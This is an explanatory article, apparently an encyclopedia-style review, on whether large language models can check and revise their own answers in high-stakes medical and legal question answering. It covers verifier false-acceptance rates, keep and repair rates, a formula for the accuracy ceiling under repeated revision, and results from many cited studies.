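# Having language models check and revise their own answers in high-stakes question answering

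## What it means for a model to check its own answer

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing with likely words. Its answers to questions usually read well, whether or not they are right. Self-checking methods aim to catch the wrong answers before a reader sees them. The model drafts an answer, a second step checks the draft, and the model rewrites it if the check finds a fault. Researchers call this self-correction, self-reflection or self-refinement, and they don't distinguish firmly between the terms. Self-checking is appealing in medicine and law because acting on a wrong answer can injure a patient or lose a case.

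### One question through the loop

Suppose a user describes a 58-year-old man who is having a heart attack, with no allergies and no history of bleeding, and asks whether to give him aspirin. The model drafts an answer saying that aspirin is contraindicated for heart attacks, meaning that doctors should avoid it. The draft is wrong because aspirin is a standard first treatment for a heart attack. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a review of 44 studies, uses the same false statement as its example of a model contradicting established medical knowledge.

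In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) ran a typical loop of checking and revising with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They first prompted the model to act as a board-certified physician, reason step by step, and then answer with a letter from A to D. They then prompted the same model to act as a critical reviewer, gave it the question with the earlier answer and reasoning, and told it to look for factual errors and logical flaws. If the reviewer finds none, it sets a flag called "satisfied" to true and the loop stops. Otherwise it returns new reasoning and a new letter, which go through the same review.

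In the aspirin case, a good review would identify the false claim about the drug and change the answer to yes. The next review would find nothing to correct, and the user would see only the final answer. For some questions, the model never reports that it is satisfied with its answer, so Zhan and colleagues capped the loop at ten rounds and also computed a majority vote over all the model's answers to those questions. Their reviewer criticises and rewrites the answer in a single reply. A pipeline can also separate these steps, so that its builder can replace the checker without changing the rest.

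### Right and wrong verdicts

The verifier is the model, prompt or program that judges whether a draft answer is right. It can go wrong in two ways.

| | Draft is right | Draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | The right answer goes out | False acceptance: the wrong answer goes out |
| **Verifier rejects** | False rejection: revision may spoil a right answer | Revision has a chance to repair the answer |

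The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts as right. Because it counts only wrong answers, a verifier can judge most answers correctly and still have a very high rate. Figures from Zhan and colleagues allow a rough estimate. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical papers, GPT-4o got 70.8% of its drafts right, which leaves about 29 wrong in every 100. It accepted more than 85 of every 100 drafts at the first review. Even if every draft it rejected was wrong, it accepted at least 14 of the 29 wrong ones, or nearly half.

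False rejection is the milder fault when a rejected draft goes to a doctor, who loses a few minutes. In an automatic loop, it makes the model replace a correct answer. For example, a reviewer might correctly object that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding and so persuade the model to abandon a "yes" that was right. Still, a verifier can be useful without being very accurate. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), a study of very small models, includes a proof that checking each step raises accuracy as long as the verifier's errors stay within certain bounds.

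### Who checks, and with what information

In self-verification, the same model writes the draft and checks it, even if the check uses a new prompt and gives the model a new role. If the model also revises the draft using only what it already knows, without documents, tools, other models or human feedback, the process is called intrinsic self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) centres its critique on this process, which is also what Zhan and colleagues used in their loop. A second reading may catch the aspirin error if it was a slip, but if the model has learned something false about aspirin, it will check the draft against the same false information.

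An external check uses information from outside the model, such as a cardiology guideline, a drug database or the result of a dose calculation. The most common way to supply documents is retrieval, in which a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, in which the system searches once, before the model starts reasoning, and cannot search again if the passages are poor.

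An agentic system lets the model decide when to search, what to search for, which other tools to use and when to stop. The model can search further when it finds a gap in the evidence, but Mishra and colleagues warn that an early error can compound from step to step.

### Where the idea came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) was one of two methods from March 2023 that made self-criticism popular. It used three prompts to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it and rewrite it using that feedback. The cycle ran for at most four rounds. The method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but the gains varied widely. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the score for writing sentences that include 20 to 30 given words rose from 15% to 45%. GPT-4's score on maths problems rose from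 92.9% to 93.1%.

A bad step in a smooth calculation is harder to spot than a missing word. In maths, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its initial answers were wrong. It therefore objected to at most 6 answers in 100 when about 25 were wrong, which means it accepted roughly three-quarters or more of its wrong answers. The gain from revision grew to over 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong. A medical question with one right answer is probably more like the maths problems than the dialogue task.

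*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the work among three components. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component turns the score into written advice that the actor reads before trying again. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the system solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. It also gained 20 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In the HotpotQA runs, though, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer key, and the actor retried only the questions it had failed, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A hospital could not check answers this way because it has no answer key for a current patient.

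In October 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without external feedback and sometimes do worse after trying. In November, *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported that models performed worse when a user challenged their answers. Other methods for checking answers include Chain-of-Verification, in which the model answers separate fact-checking questions about its draft, and self-consistency, which samples several answers to one question and takes the most common.

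### Models that already re-examine their work

Those early experiments used models that answered more or less directly unless prompted otherwise. In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For a medical question, the steps might go from the symptoms to the likely diagnoses and then to the treatment. At first, users got models to write these steps by asking for them in the prompt.

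Reasoning models check their own answers as a result of training. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt many problems and rewards successful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with a template that required only a reasoning process followed by a final answer. During training, the model increasingly went back over its work and tried other solutions, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Its results on maths and coding also improved.

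A reasoning model has usually checked its draft once already, so any check a pipeline adds is a second one. The value of the first check is disputed. *FoE* (2026) defines a reflection as a continuous passage in which the model explicitly doubts or verifies its work, and argues that the first solution such a model reaches is the best one. *First Try Matters* (2025) found, across several models and datasets, that reflections mostly confirm the first candidate answer and seldom overturn it. Either way, the errors left in the draft are ones the model did not correct when it checked its own work. Improving the draft through another check by the same model, with the same information, is probably harder than it was in 2023, and results from older models may not carry over.

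### What makes a question high-stakes

The most obvious sign of a high-stakes question is that a wrong answer does harm. Basu and Huynh list misdiagnosis and inappropriate treatment among the possible results of hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. Invented guidelines and citations are errors of the same kind. The harm matters more because readers often don't catch the mistakes.

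Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 members of the public chatbot advice on five common complaints. When the advice about chest pain was wrong, 27% agreed that it was accurate and 31% were neutral. For wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision, 36% agreed. People did much better on heartburn, where 77% recognised the bad advice. These percentages are approximate because Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was wrong without a clinician's review. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, from the MIT Media Lab, describes a separate experiment in which 300 people could not reliably tell a model's medical answers from a doctor's.

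Doctors trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each worked through six written cases with ChatGPT's suggestions available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the rest. Looking at the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

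Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Because the suggestions were simulated, the experiment measures deference to a supposed machine and provides little evidence about any particular model.

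*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high-school graduates saw science and maths problems that they had little chance of solving, each with a model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw the answer alone accepted 57.3% of them, and those who also saw an argument in its favour accepted 66.0%. The reported accuracy figures imply that acceptance of right answers rose from about 61% to 75%, and of wrong ones from about 53% to 58%, so the explanations carried some information. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lowest when participants saw arguments both for and against (40.9%). With 25 people in each group, the smaller differences could easily be chance.

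Experts may benefit more from explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 radiologists on 20 real cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked without a model, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But when the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they saw the step-by-step reasoning or the brief output. Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping doctors catch errors, which this result makes less certain. It is therefore a strong assumption that readers will catch the errors a pipeline's verifier misses.

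### The question sets

Most evidence on self-checking comes from fixed sets of questions with known answers, and a few of these sets are used very often. The MedQA test set has 1,273 multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exams. The PubMedQA test set has 500 questions built from the abstracts of biomedical papers, and it tests careful reading of evidence more than exam knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They wanted a harder test because models were already scoring above 90% on popular older ones.

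A verifier could also send back more right answers than wrong ones on MedQA. *MedReflect* (2025) lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 93.3% on that test, which works out to about 85 wrong drafts and nearly 1,190 right ones. If the verifier wrongly rejected one right draft in ten, it would send back about 119 right answers for revision, compared with at most 85 wrong ones.

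## Working out whether a second pass can help

A second pass makes sense only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. This is usually true of equations. Finding a number x for which x³ + 2x = 33 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 3 works by substituting it, since 27 + 6 = 33. Substitution exposes a wrong answer no matter how the mistake arose. If a model states from memory that the maximum daily dose of a drug is 4 grams, there is no similar way to test the number. Unless the model can look the dose up, it has to rely on the same memory that produced the answer.

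In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model write 128 answers to each question, judge them all and discard the ones it rated poorly. They call the increase in accuracy from the full set to the remaining answers the generation-verification gap. It is a form of verifier gain, which is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all drafts.

On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest of four Qwen-2 models answered about 41% correctly, and discarding answers based on each model's own checks raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking only means looking for repeated numbers, the same procedure raised the largest model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. The three smaller models gained almost nothing, so even a simple check can be too hard for some models.

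### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Language models can recognise a right answer that they could not have produced, much as people often recognise a name that they could not have recalled. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a made-up drug that cures a made-up disease. During training they repeatedly asked each model to produce the answer and, separately, to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The models learned to recognise right answers before they could produce them. With enough training the two abilities usually converged, but when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers and kept more of the ability to recognise them.

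The researchers also changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. This is worrying for medicine, where guidelines change and a new guideline does not always state that the old advice is wrong. A model trained on both might write the current dose in its own drafts and still approve a draft that gives the old dose.

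Commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google about stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both produce and recognise the answer for well-covered facts, and could do neither for obscure ones. For facts in between, they were better at recognising the right answer than at producing it. On basketball games from around 2013, for example, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

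Letting the model reason for longer did not close the gap. Across the three subjects, raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left its rate of right answers at 45%. It accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but also more false ones (39%, up from 36%).

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the trivia facts were common enough in the training data for both abilities to have converged, but that explanation does not fit well with a best score of 41%. The source of the wrong answers may better explain the difference. Davidson and colleagues made their false basketball scores by randomly shifting the true ones by up to ten points, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model already found its own wrong answer likely, so it probably has more trouble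 rejecting it. Self-verification is closer to the trivia experiment, so the 88% rejection rate probably overstates how well a model would catch its own mistakes.

### Keep rate and repair rate

Catching some wrong answers is not enough, because revision also puts right answers at risk. The keep rate is the share of right drafts that are still right after revision. The repair rate is the share of wrong drafts that become right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, call them the confidence level and the critique score. Every right answer after a revision either started right and stayed right, or started wrong and became right. Adding the two groups gives:

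> new accuracy = old accuracy × keep rate + (1 − old accuracy) × repair rate

Suppose the keep rate is 0.97 and the repair rate is 0.20, and a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right. Revision spoils 24 of its 800 right drafts and repairs 40 of its 200 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 81.6%. Now suppose a better model has the same keep and repair rates but starts at 92%. Revision spoils about 28 of its 920 right drafts and repairs 16 of its 80 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 90.8%. The better model loses accuracy because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

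Each rate depends on both the verifier's verdicts and the quality of the rewriting. A verifier that rejects 6% of right drafts and 40% of wrong ones would produce the rates in this example if rewriting made half of the rejected right drafts wrong and corrected half of the rejected wrong ones. In a loop that leaves accepted drafts unchanged, the repair rate can't exceed the share of wrong drafts that the verifier rejects. If the verifier accepts 60% of wrong drafts, even perfect rewriting would repair only 40% of them.

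Revision raises accuracy only when it repairs more answers than it spoils:

> (1 − old accuracy) × repair rate > old accuracy × (1 − keep rate)

This condition becomes much harder to meet as models improve. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that the repair rate must be more than 3 times the share of right answers spoiled for a model that starts at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times for one that starts at 95%. At 95%, a procedure that spoils more than one right answer in 19 will lower accuracy even if it repairs every error. For o3, which scores 93.3% on MedQA, the multiple is about 14, so a revision step that spoiled 1% of its right answers would have to repair about 14% of its wrong ones to break even.

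Accuracy before and after revision does not reveal how often revision repairs wrong answers or how often it spoils right ones. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising its answers. Only 9 drafts were wrong, so revision could have spoiled 8 right answers and repaired no errors, spoiled 17 and repaired all 9, or done something in between. To tell these cases apart, a builder has to record whether each answer was right before and after revision.

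A repair rate can also overstate how well a model corrects its answers to multiple-choice questions. Once a model's first answer to a four-choice question has been ruled out, a random pick among the other three is right 33.3% of the time, as *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) points out. A doctor's open question about a dose or a diagnosis has no short list of answers to guess from.

### The ceiling on repeated revision

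Yang and colleagues extend the equation to any number of rounds by assuming that both rates stay the same. Write a for accuracy, k for the keep rate and r for the repair rate. Rearranging the equation gives:

> new a = r + (k − r) × old a

Accuracy stops changing when the new value equals the old one. Calling that value c gives c = r + (k − r) × c, and solving for c gives the ceiling:

> c = r / (1 − k + r)

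Subtracting c from both sides of the equation for one round shows how accuracy approaches this level:

> new a − c = (k − r) × (old a − c)

Each round multiplies the distance from the ceiling by k − r. A model is normally more likely to end up right if it started right, so k is larger than r and the multiplier lies between 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore moves closer to the ceiling each round without crossing it, rising if it started below and falling if it started above. Revision helps only when the starting accuracy is below the ceiling, which is equivalent to the break-even condition.

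With a keep rate of 0.97 (the share of correct answers that stay correct) and a repair rate of 0.20 (the share of wrong answers that get corrected), repeated revision moves accuracy toward a limit of 0.20 / (0.03 + 0.20), or about 87%. Each round closes 23% of the remaining gap between current accuracy and that limit.

| Rounds of revision | Model starting at 80% | Model starting at 92% |
|---|---|---|
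| 0 | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

After ten rounds, less than one percentage point of the original 12-point difference remains. Every extra round makes the stronger model's answers worse.

If the verifier prevents revision from spoiling any right answer, the keep rate is 1 and the ceiling becomes 100%. With the same repair rate of 0.20, the model that starts at 80% would then reach 93.4% after five rounds. The Reflexion runs that used an answer key to decide which questions to retry had this keep rate of 1. Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer external checks, which can approximate an answer key, over further rounds of intrinsic self-correction.

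The wording of the revision prompt can change the ceiling. When Yang and colleagues used "Are you sure?" with Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, its accuracy on school maths problems fell round by round towards a ceiling below its starting point. They suggest testing several prompts and choosing the one with the highest ceiling. That advice suits many rounds of revision better than a single pass. A cautious prompt with a keep rate of 0.995 and a repair rate of 0.05 has a ceiling of about 91%, but in one round it raises accuracy from 80% to only 80.6%. The prompt in the worked example has a lower ceiling but reaches 81.6%.

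### How far to trust the forecast

The equation for a single round is true by definition because it only counts answers. The forecast for later rounds depends on the rates staying constant, which has to be tested with data.

Yang and colleagues tested the forecast with eight models and eight datasets covering maths, programming, general knowledge and reading. They measured the two rates in one round of revision, used them to predict an accuracy curve, and compared it with the results of five actual rounds. The curves matched closely. They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100%, and it converged on the same final value each time, falling to that value even when all the starting answers were right.

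The evidence is narrower than the number of models and datasets suggests. The researchers tested only some of the 64 possible pairings of model and dataset because of the cost. Five of the eight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The other three were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen-Max, and none of the eight was a reasoning model. To prompt a revision, the researchers repeated the question without requesting any criticism of the earlier answer. The evidence that the rates stay constant from round to round comes only from Llama3-8B.

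The repair rate will probably fall with each round, because the errors that remain are increasingly ones the model can't repair. Suppose that half of a model's errors are slips, which it repairs 40% of the time, and the other half come from false beliefs, which it never repairs. The repair rate is 20% in the first round. It drops to 15% in the second, because false beliefs now account for a larger share of the errors, and to below 11% in the third. The real ceiling would then be lower than the one forecast from the first round.

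The keep rate can change too. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that open-ended answers drifted in meaning as revisions accumulated, and that more and more right answers became wrong. Multiple-choice answers were more stable, but the models rarely changed the wrong answers. In both formats, accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds. A forecast based on the first round is therefore likely to be too optimistic about later rounds when the task is a written medical or legal answer.

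The rates also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich measured them on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, where one model solved each problem again after reading another model's solution. A single pair of rates for all the problems predicted the resulting accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points on average. When the mix contained only one level at a time, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points. A hospital that measures its rates on exam questions could likewise mispredict accuracy on its own patients' cases.

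The worked example gives both models the same rates, which may overstate how much revision helps the stronger one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models repaired their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model, and suggests that strong models' errors are deeper. If the model at 92% accuracy repaired only 12% of its errors, it would need a keep rate of nearly 99% to break even. A strong model may well have a higher keep rate, so starting accuracy alone doesn't determine whether revision will help. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

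### A proof that a weak verifier can help

A theorem in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025) sets a much looser condition. In its simplified task, a model needs a fixed number of steps to reach an answer, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. A verifier checks each step, and the model retries a rejected step from the same point until the verifier accepts one. Checking then improves accuracy whenever the verifier's false rejection and false acceptance rates add up to less than 1. The rates for random guessing add up to exactly 1, so any verifier that beats guessing will help in this setting.

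For example, suppose 90% of the model's proposed steps are right, and the verifier wrongly rejects 20% of the right steps and wrongly accepts 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposed steps, it accepts 72 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so about 93.5% of the accepted steps are right. For a five-step answer, the chance that every step is right rises from 59% to about 71%.

This condition doesn't depend on the starting accuracy because it assumes that each retry is a fresh attempt, with the same chance of being right as the first. That assumption greatly affects the result. In the earlier example, the model started at 92% accuracy and fell to 90.8% after revision, using a verifier that rejected 6% of right drafts and 40% of wrong ones. If we treat the whole answer as one step with a single retry, and that retry has a 92% chance of being right, accuracy would instead rise to 94.5%, because revision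 would seldom spoil a right draft and would fix nearly all of the wrong drafts that the verifier rejected.

A model is unlikely to be right 92% of the time on questions it has just got wrong, especially when the error comes from a false belief. An extension of the proof partly addresses this by allowing that a rejected step may be a sign that the problem is too hard for the model, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. The limit on false rejections then becomes stricter.

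The proof also assumes unlimited retries. False rejections use up attempts, so the researchers consider them worse than false acceptances when retries are limited. That ranking reflects the amount of computing used, and in medicine false acceptances will often be worse.

The accompanying experiments used models with 1 million to 16 million parameters, which the researchers trained from scratch to multiply numbers and solve sudoku puzzles. Checking generally improved accuracy when the models seldom rejected correct steps, though some of the smallest models did not benefit. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers, raised accuracy on familiar kinds of multiplication problems. It also led the verifiers to reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones. The researchers leave open whether their findings carry over to large language models.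 If the change in the verifiers does, a reasoning model's built-in check could become more likely to pass a wrong answer even as the model's test scores improve.

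## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer

The simplest second pass is intrinsic self-correction, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own draft without outside help. Whether this raises accuracy depends mostly on the kind of question, but also on small details of the procedure.

### The prompts and the stopping rule

Zhan and colleagues built a loop in which the model reviews its own answer for up to ten rounds. The model must reply in JSON so that a program can read the "satisfied" flag and either release the answer or send the revised one back for review.

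The model rewrites a draft only when it does not signal that it is "satisfied", so most drafts stay unchanged. Huang and colleagues instead had the model answer again in every round, whether or not it was satisfied. In each round, one call produced a critique and another used the critique to answer the question again, so a correct answer was kept only if the model repeated it. Including the draft, one round took three calls and two rounds took five.

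A gate can also block everything. In one run that Zhang examined, the open model OLMo-3-7B reviewed its answers to 1,319 school maths problems and had to reply KEEP or CHANGE. It chose to keep 869 answers, and another 432 replies contained no clear decision, which the program treated as KEEP. Revision didn't change whether any answer was right, so the model had 533 right answers before and after. Someone who saw only the score might have thought that the model had confirmed its answers, although it gave no clear decision on a third of them.

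### Gains that came from the answer key

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reran several published self-correction methods to find out where their gains came from. They first used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, as Shinn and colleagues had done with *Reflexion*. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Then they took away the answer key and let the model decide whether to change its answer. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after two.

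Most of the first result could have come from the answer key alone. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing at random among those the key had not yet ruled out would correct a quarter of the errors on the first retry and half within two retries. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

GPT-4's accuracy on the same test changed much less, going from 82.0% to 79.5% and then 80.0% without the answer key, and reaching 85.5% with it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 200 of the questions, so the first drop amounts to five answers. Across all the models and tests, though, they found no case where intrinsic self-correction raised accuracy.

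Part of the gain in *Self-Refine* came from fuller instructions. On the task of writing sentences with given words, the feedback prompt explained the requirement more fully than the first prompt did. With the original prompts, Huang and colleagues found that revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Builders can run the same test by moving whatever the critique prompt asks for into the first prompt and checking whether the second pass still improves the answer.

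A method that calls the model several times should beat other methods that use the same number of calls. The last comparison tested this for debate, in which copies of one model read and criticise each other's answers. Huang and colleagues found that, on school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% using debate with nine responses per question and 88.2% using self-consistency, a simple majority vote, with the same number.

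These results are for models that are three years old, and later work has overturned the blanket conclusion in the paper's title, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The three objections to how people measured the gains still apply to newer studies.

### Results on medical exams

Zhan and colleagues tested their gated loop on MedQA, on PubMedQA and on HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish exams for medical specialists.

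| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o, draft → final | GPT-4o-mini, draft → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

For GPT-4o, these changes amount to about 13 more correct answers on MedQA, two fewer on HeadQA and nine fewer on PubMedQA, for a net gain of about two across all 2,017 questions.

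Even the net gain of 13 correct answers on MedQA may be due to chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if revision repaired 13 answers and spoiled none, but it could easily explain the gain if revision repaired 60 and spoiled 47. Both cases are possible, because GPT-4o left more than 85% of its drafts on each set unchanged, which still allows for up to 190 rewritten answers on MedQA.

More rounds did not help. Accuracy settled after a few rounds, and hardly any questions came near the limit of ten. GPT-4o-mini revised its answers more often than GPT-4o, and its accuracy on MedQA went up and down between rounds without steadily improving.

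PubMedQA, which asks whether a paper's abstract supports a conclusion (yes, no or maybe), is the only question set on which both models became less accurate. A model looking for flaws can nearly always find some reason for doubt in an abstract, which may lead it to abandon a right answer. Zhang found a similar pattern on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, where revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 open models. It lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Models seem to pick up little new information when they reread a passage.

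### Logic puzzles and expert questions

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) reports much better results on tasks where a model can check its answer. Five models were given Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Finding a solution can be very hard, but the model can check one by substituting the values into the conditions. Revision removed about two-thirds of the models' errors on average.

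The same paper reports smaller gains on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. Stav and colleagues published the share of answers that moved in each direction, so we can calculate keep and repair rates. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the logic problems, 75.6% of all answers stayed right, none went from right to wrong, 17.9% went from wrong to right, and 6.4% stayed wrong. The keep rate is therefore 100%, and the repair rate is 17.9 / (17.9 + 6.4), or 74%.

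| Model and task | Draft → revised accuracy | Keep rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | 75.6% → 93.6% | 100% | 74% |
| Mistral Large, logic | 34.6% → 65.0% | 94% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% → 35.4% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% → 20.0% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% → 13.5% | 23% | 12% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its HLE answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. These percentages fit a set of 161 questions, which would mean 17 answers corrected, 15 made wrong and a net gain of two. If both rates stayed the same, further rounds of revision would raise its accuracy to at most about 37%.

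Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers but still improved, because it had so few right answers to lose. Its revised answers were right 23% of the time when the draft had been right and 12% of the time when the draft had been wrong, which looks more like fresh guessing than correction. On an exam where the model started at 90%, the same rates would lower its score to about 22%. Its rates would surely be better on an easier exam, but a gain on questions that a model nearly always gets wrong is a poor guide to how revision will affect an assistant that is usually right.

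On logic problems, Stav and colleagues asked directly for a revised answer, but on HLE they asked for a written critique first. That extra step could explain some of the difference in keep rates between the two tasks. They also compared each revised answer only with the single draft, so Huang and colleagues' objection about equal compute remains open.

Results on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, give better support for the role of checking. All models followed the same three steps, and Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily someone could check an answer to each type of task. Revision tended to help more on types rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). On tasks rated low for both checkability and reasoning, such as recommending a film, revision had no effect or made the answers worse.

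Models can have trouble checking their own answers even when the subject matter is formal. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested models on writing formal specifications, including descriptions of planning problems in a language called PDDL. Among 2,400 PDDL results, self-review broke 254 correct ones and repaired 159 incorrect ones. Over all the runs in the study, repair guided by a model's own diagnosis had a keep rate of 88%, against 99% when a deterministic program made the diagnosis. A planning file can follow all the rules of the language and still describe the wrong problem, which is probably why the model could not test it the way it can test a solution to a logic puzzle.

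Checking an answer to a medical or legal question can require both comparing it with the question and verifying facts that the question doesn't contain. If a patient's notes mention a penicillin allergy and the draft recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, the model can find the conflict by comparing the two. It can also redo a dose calculation using the patient's weight from the notes. But if the draft uses an outdated dose per kilogram, nothing in the question would expose the mistake.

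### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested three models on 500 of the more complex school maths problems. DeepSeek-Chat was by far the most accurate, at 94%, but repaired the smallest share of its errors. The paper calls this, its main finding, the accuracy-correction paradox.

DeepSeek-Chat's repair rate is based on far fewer errors than the other two. GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168 errors (27%), Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 of 148 (29%), and DeepSeek-Chat repaired 5 of 30 (17%). At the other models' rate, DeepSeek-Chat would have repaired about eight, so the single-pass version of the paradox depends on a difference of three maths problems. The paper's 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat runs from 6% to 35% and covers nearly all of the other two models' intervals.

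The gap is much clearer after three rounds of checking and solving again. DeepSeek-Chat corrected only six of its 30 errors (20%), while GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 61%. The difference is too large to be due to chance. However, the researcher ran these tests only on answers already known to be wrong, so the results don't show how many correct answers the same three rounds would have made wrong.

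The paper calls strong models' errors "deeper" because these models misread the problem or reason badly, while weaker models make arithmetic slips, which are easier to fix. This is plausible, but each model classified its own errors, and a model that could do so reliably would presumably have corrected more of them. The reported shares for DeepSeek-Chat (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from all 30 errors, though they would fit a sample of nine.

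Results for newer models are mixed. Going by the shares that Stav and colleagues published, Gemini 3 Pro Preview repaired 9% of its errors on the open-ended part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, while the four weaker models repaired between 14% and 24%. On the multiple-choice part it repaired 25%, a larger share than three of the other four models did, and on the logic problems it repaired every error. Stronger models may well make errors that are harder to fix, but this depends on the task.

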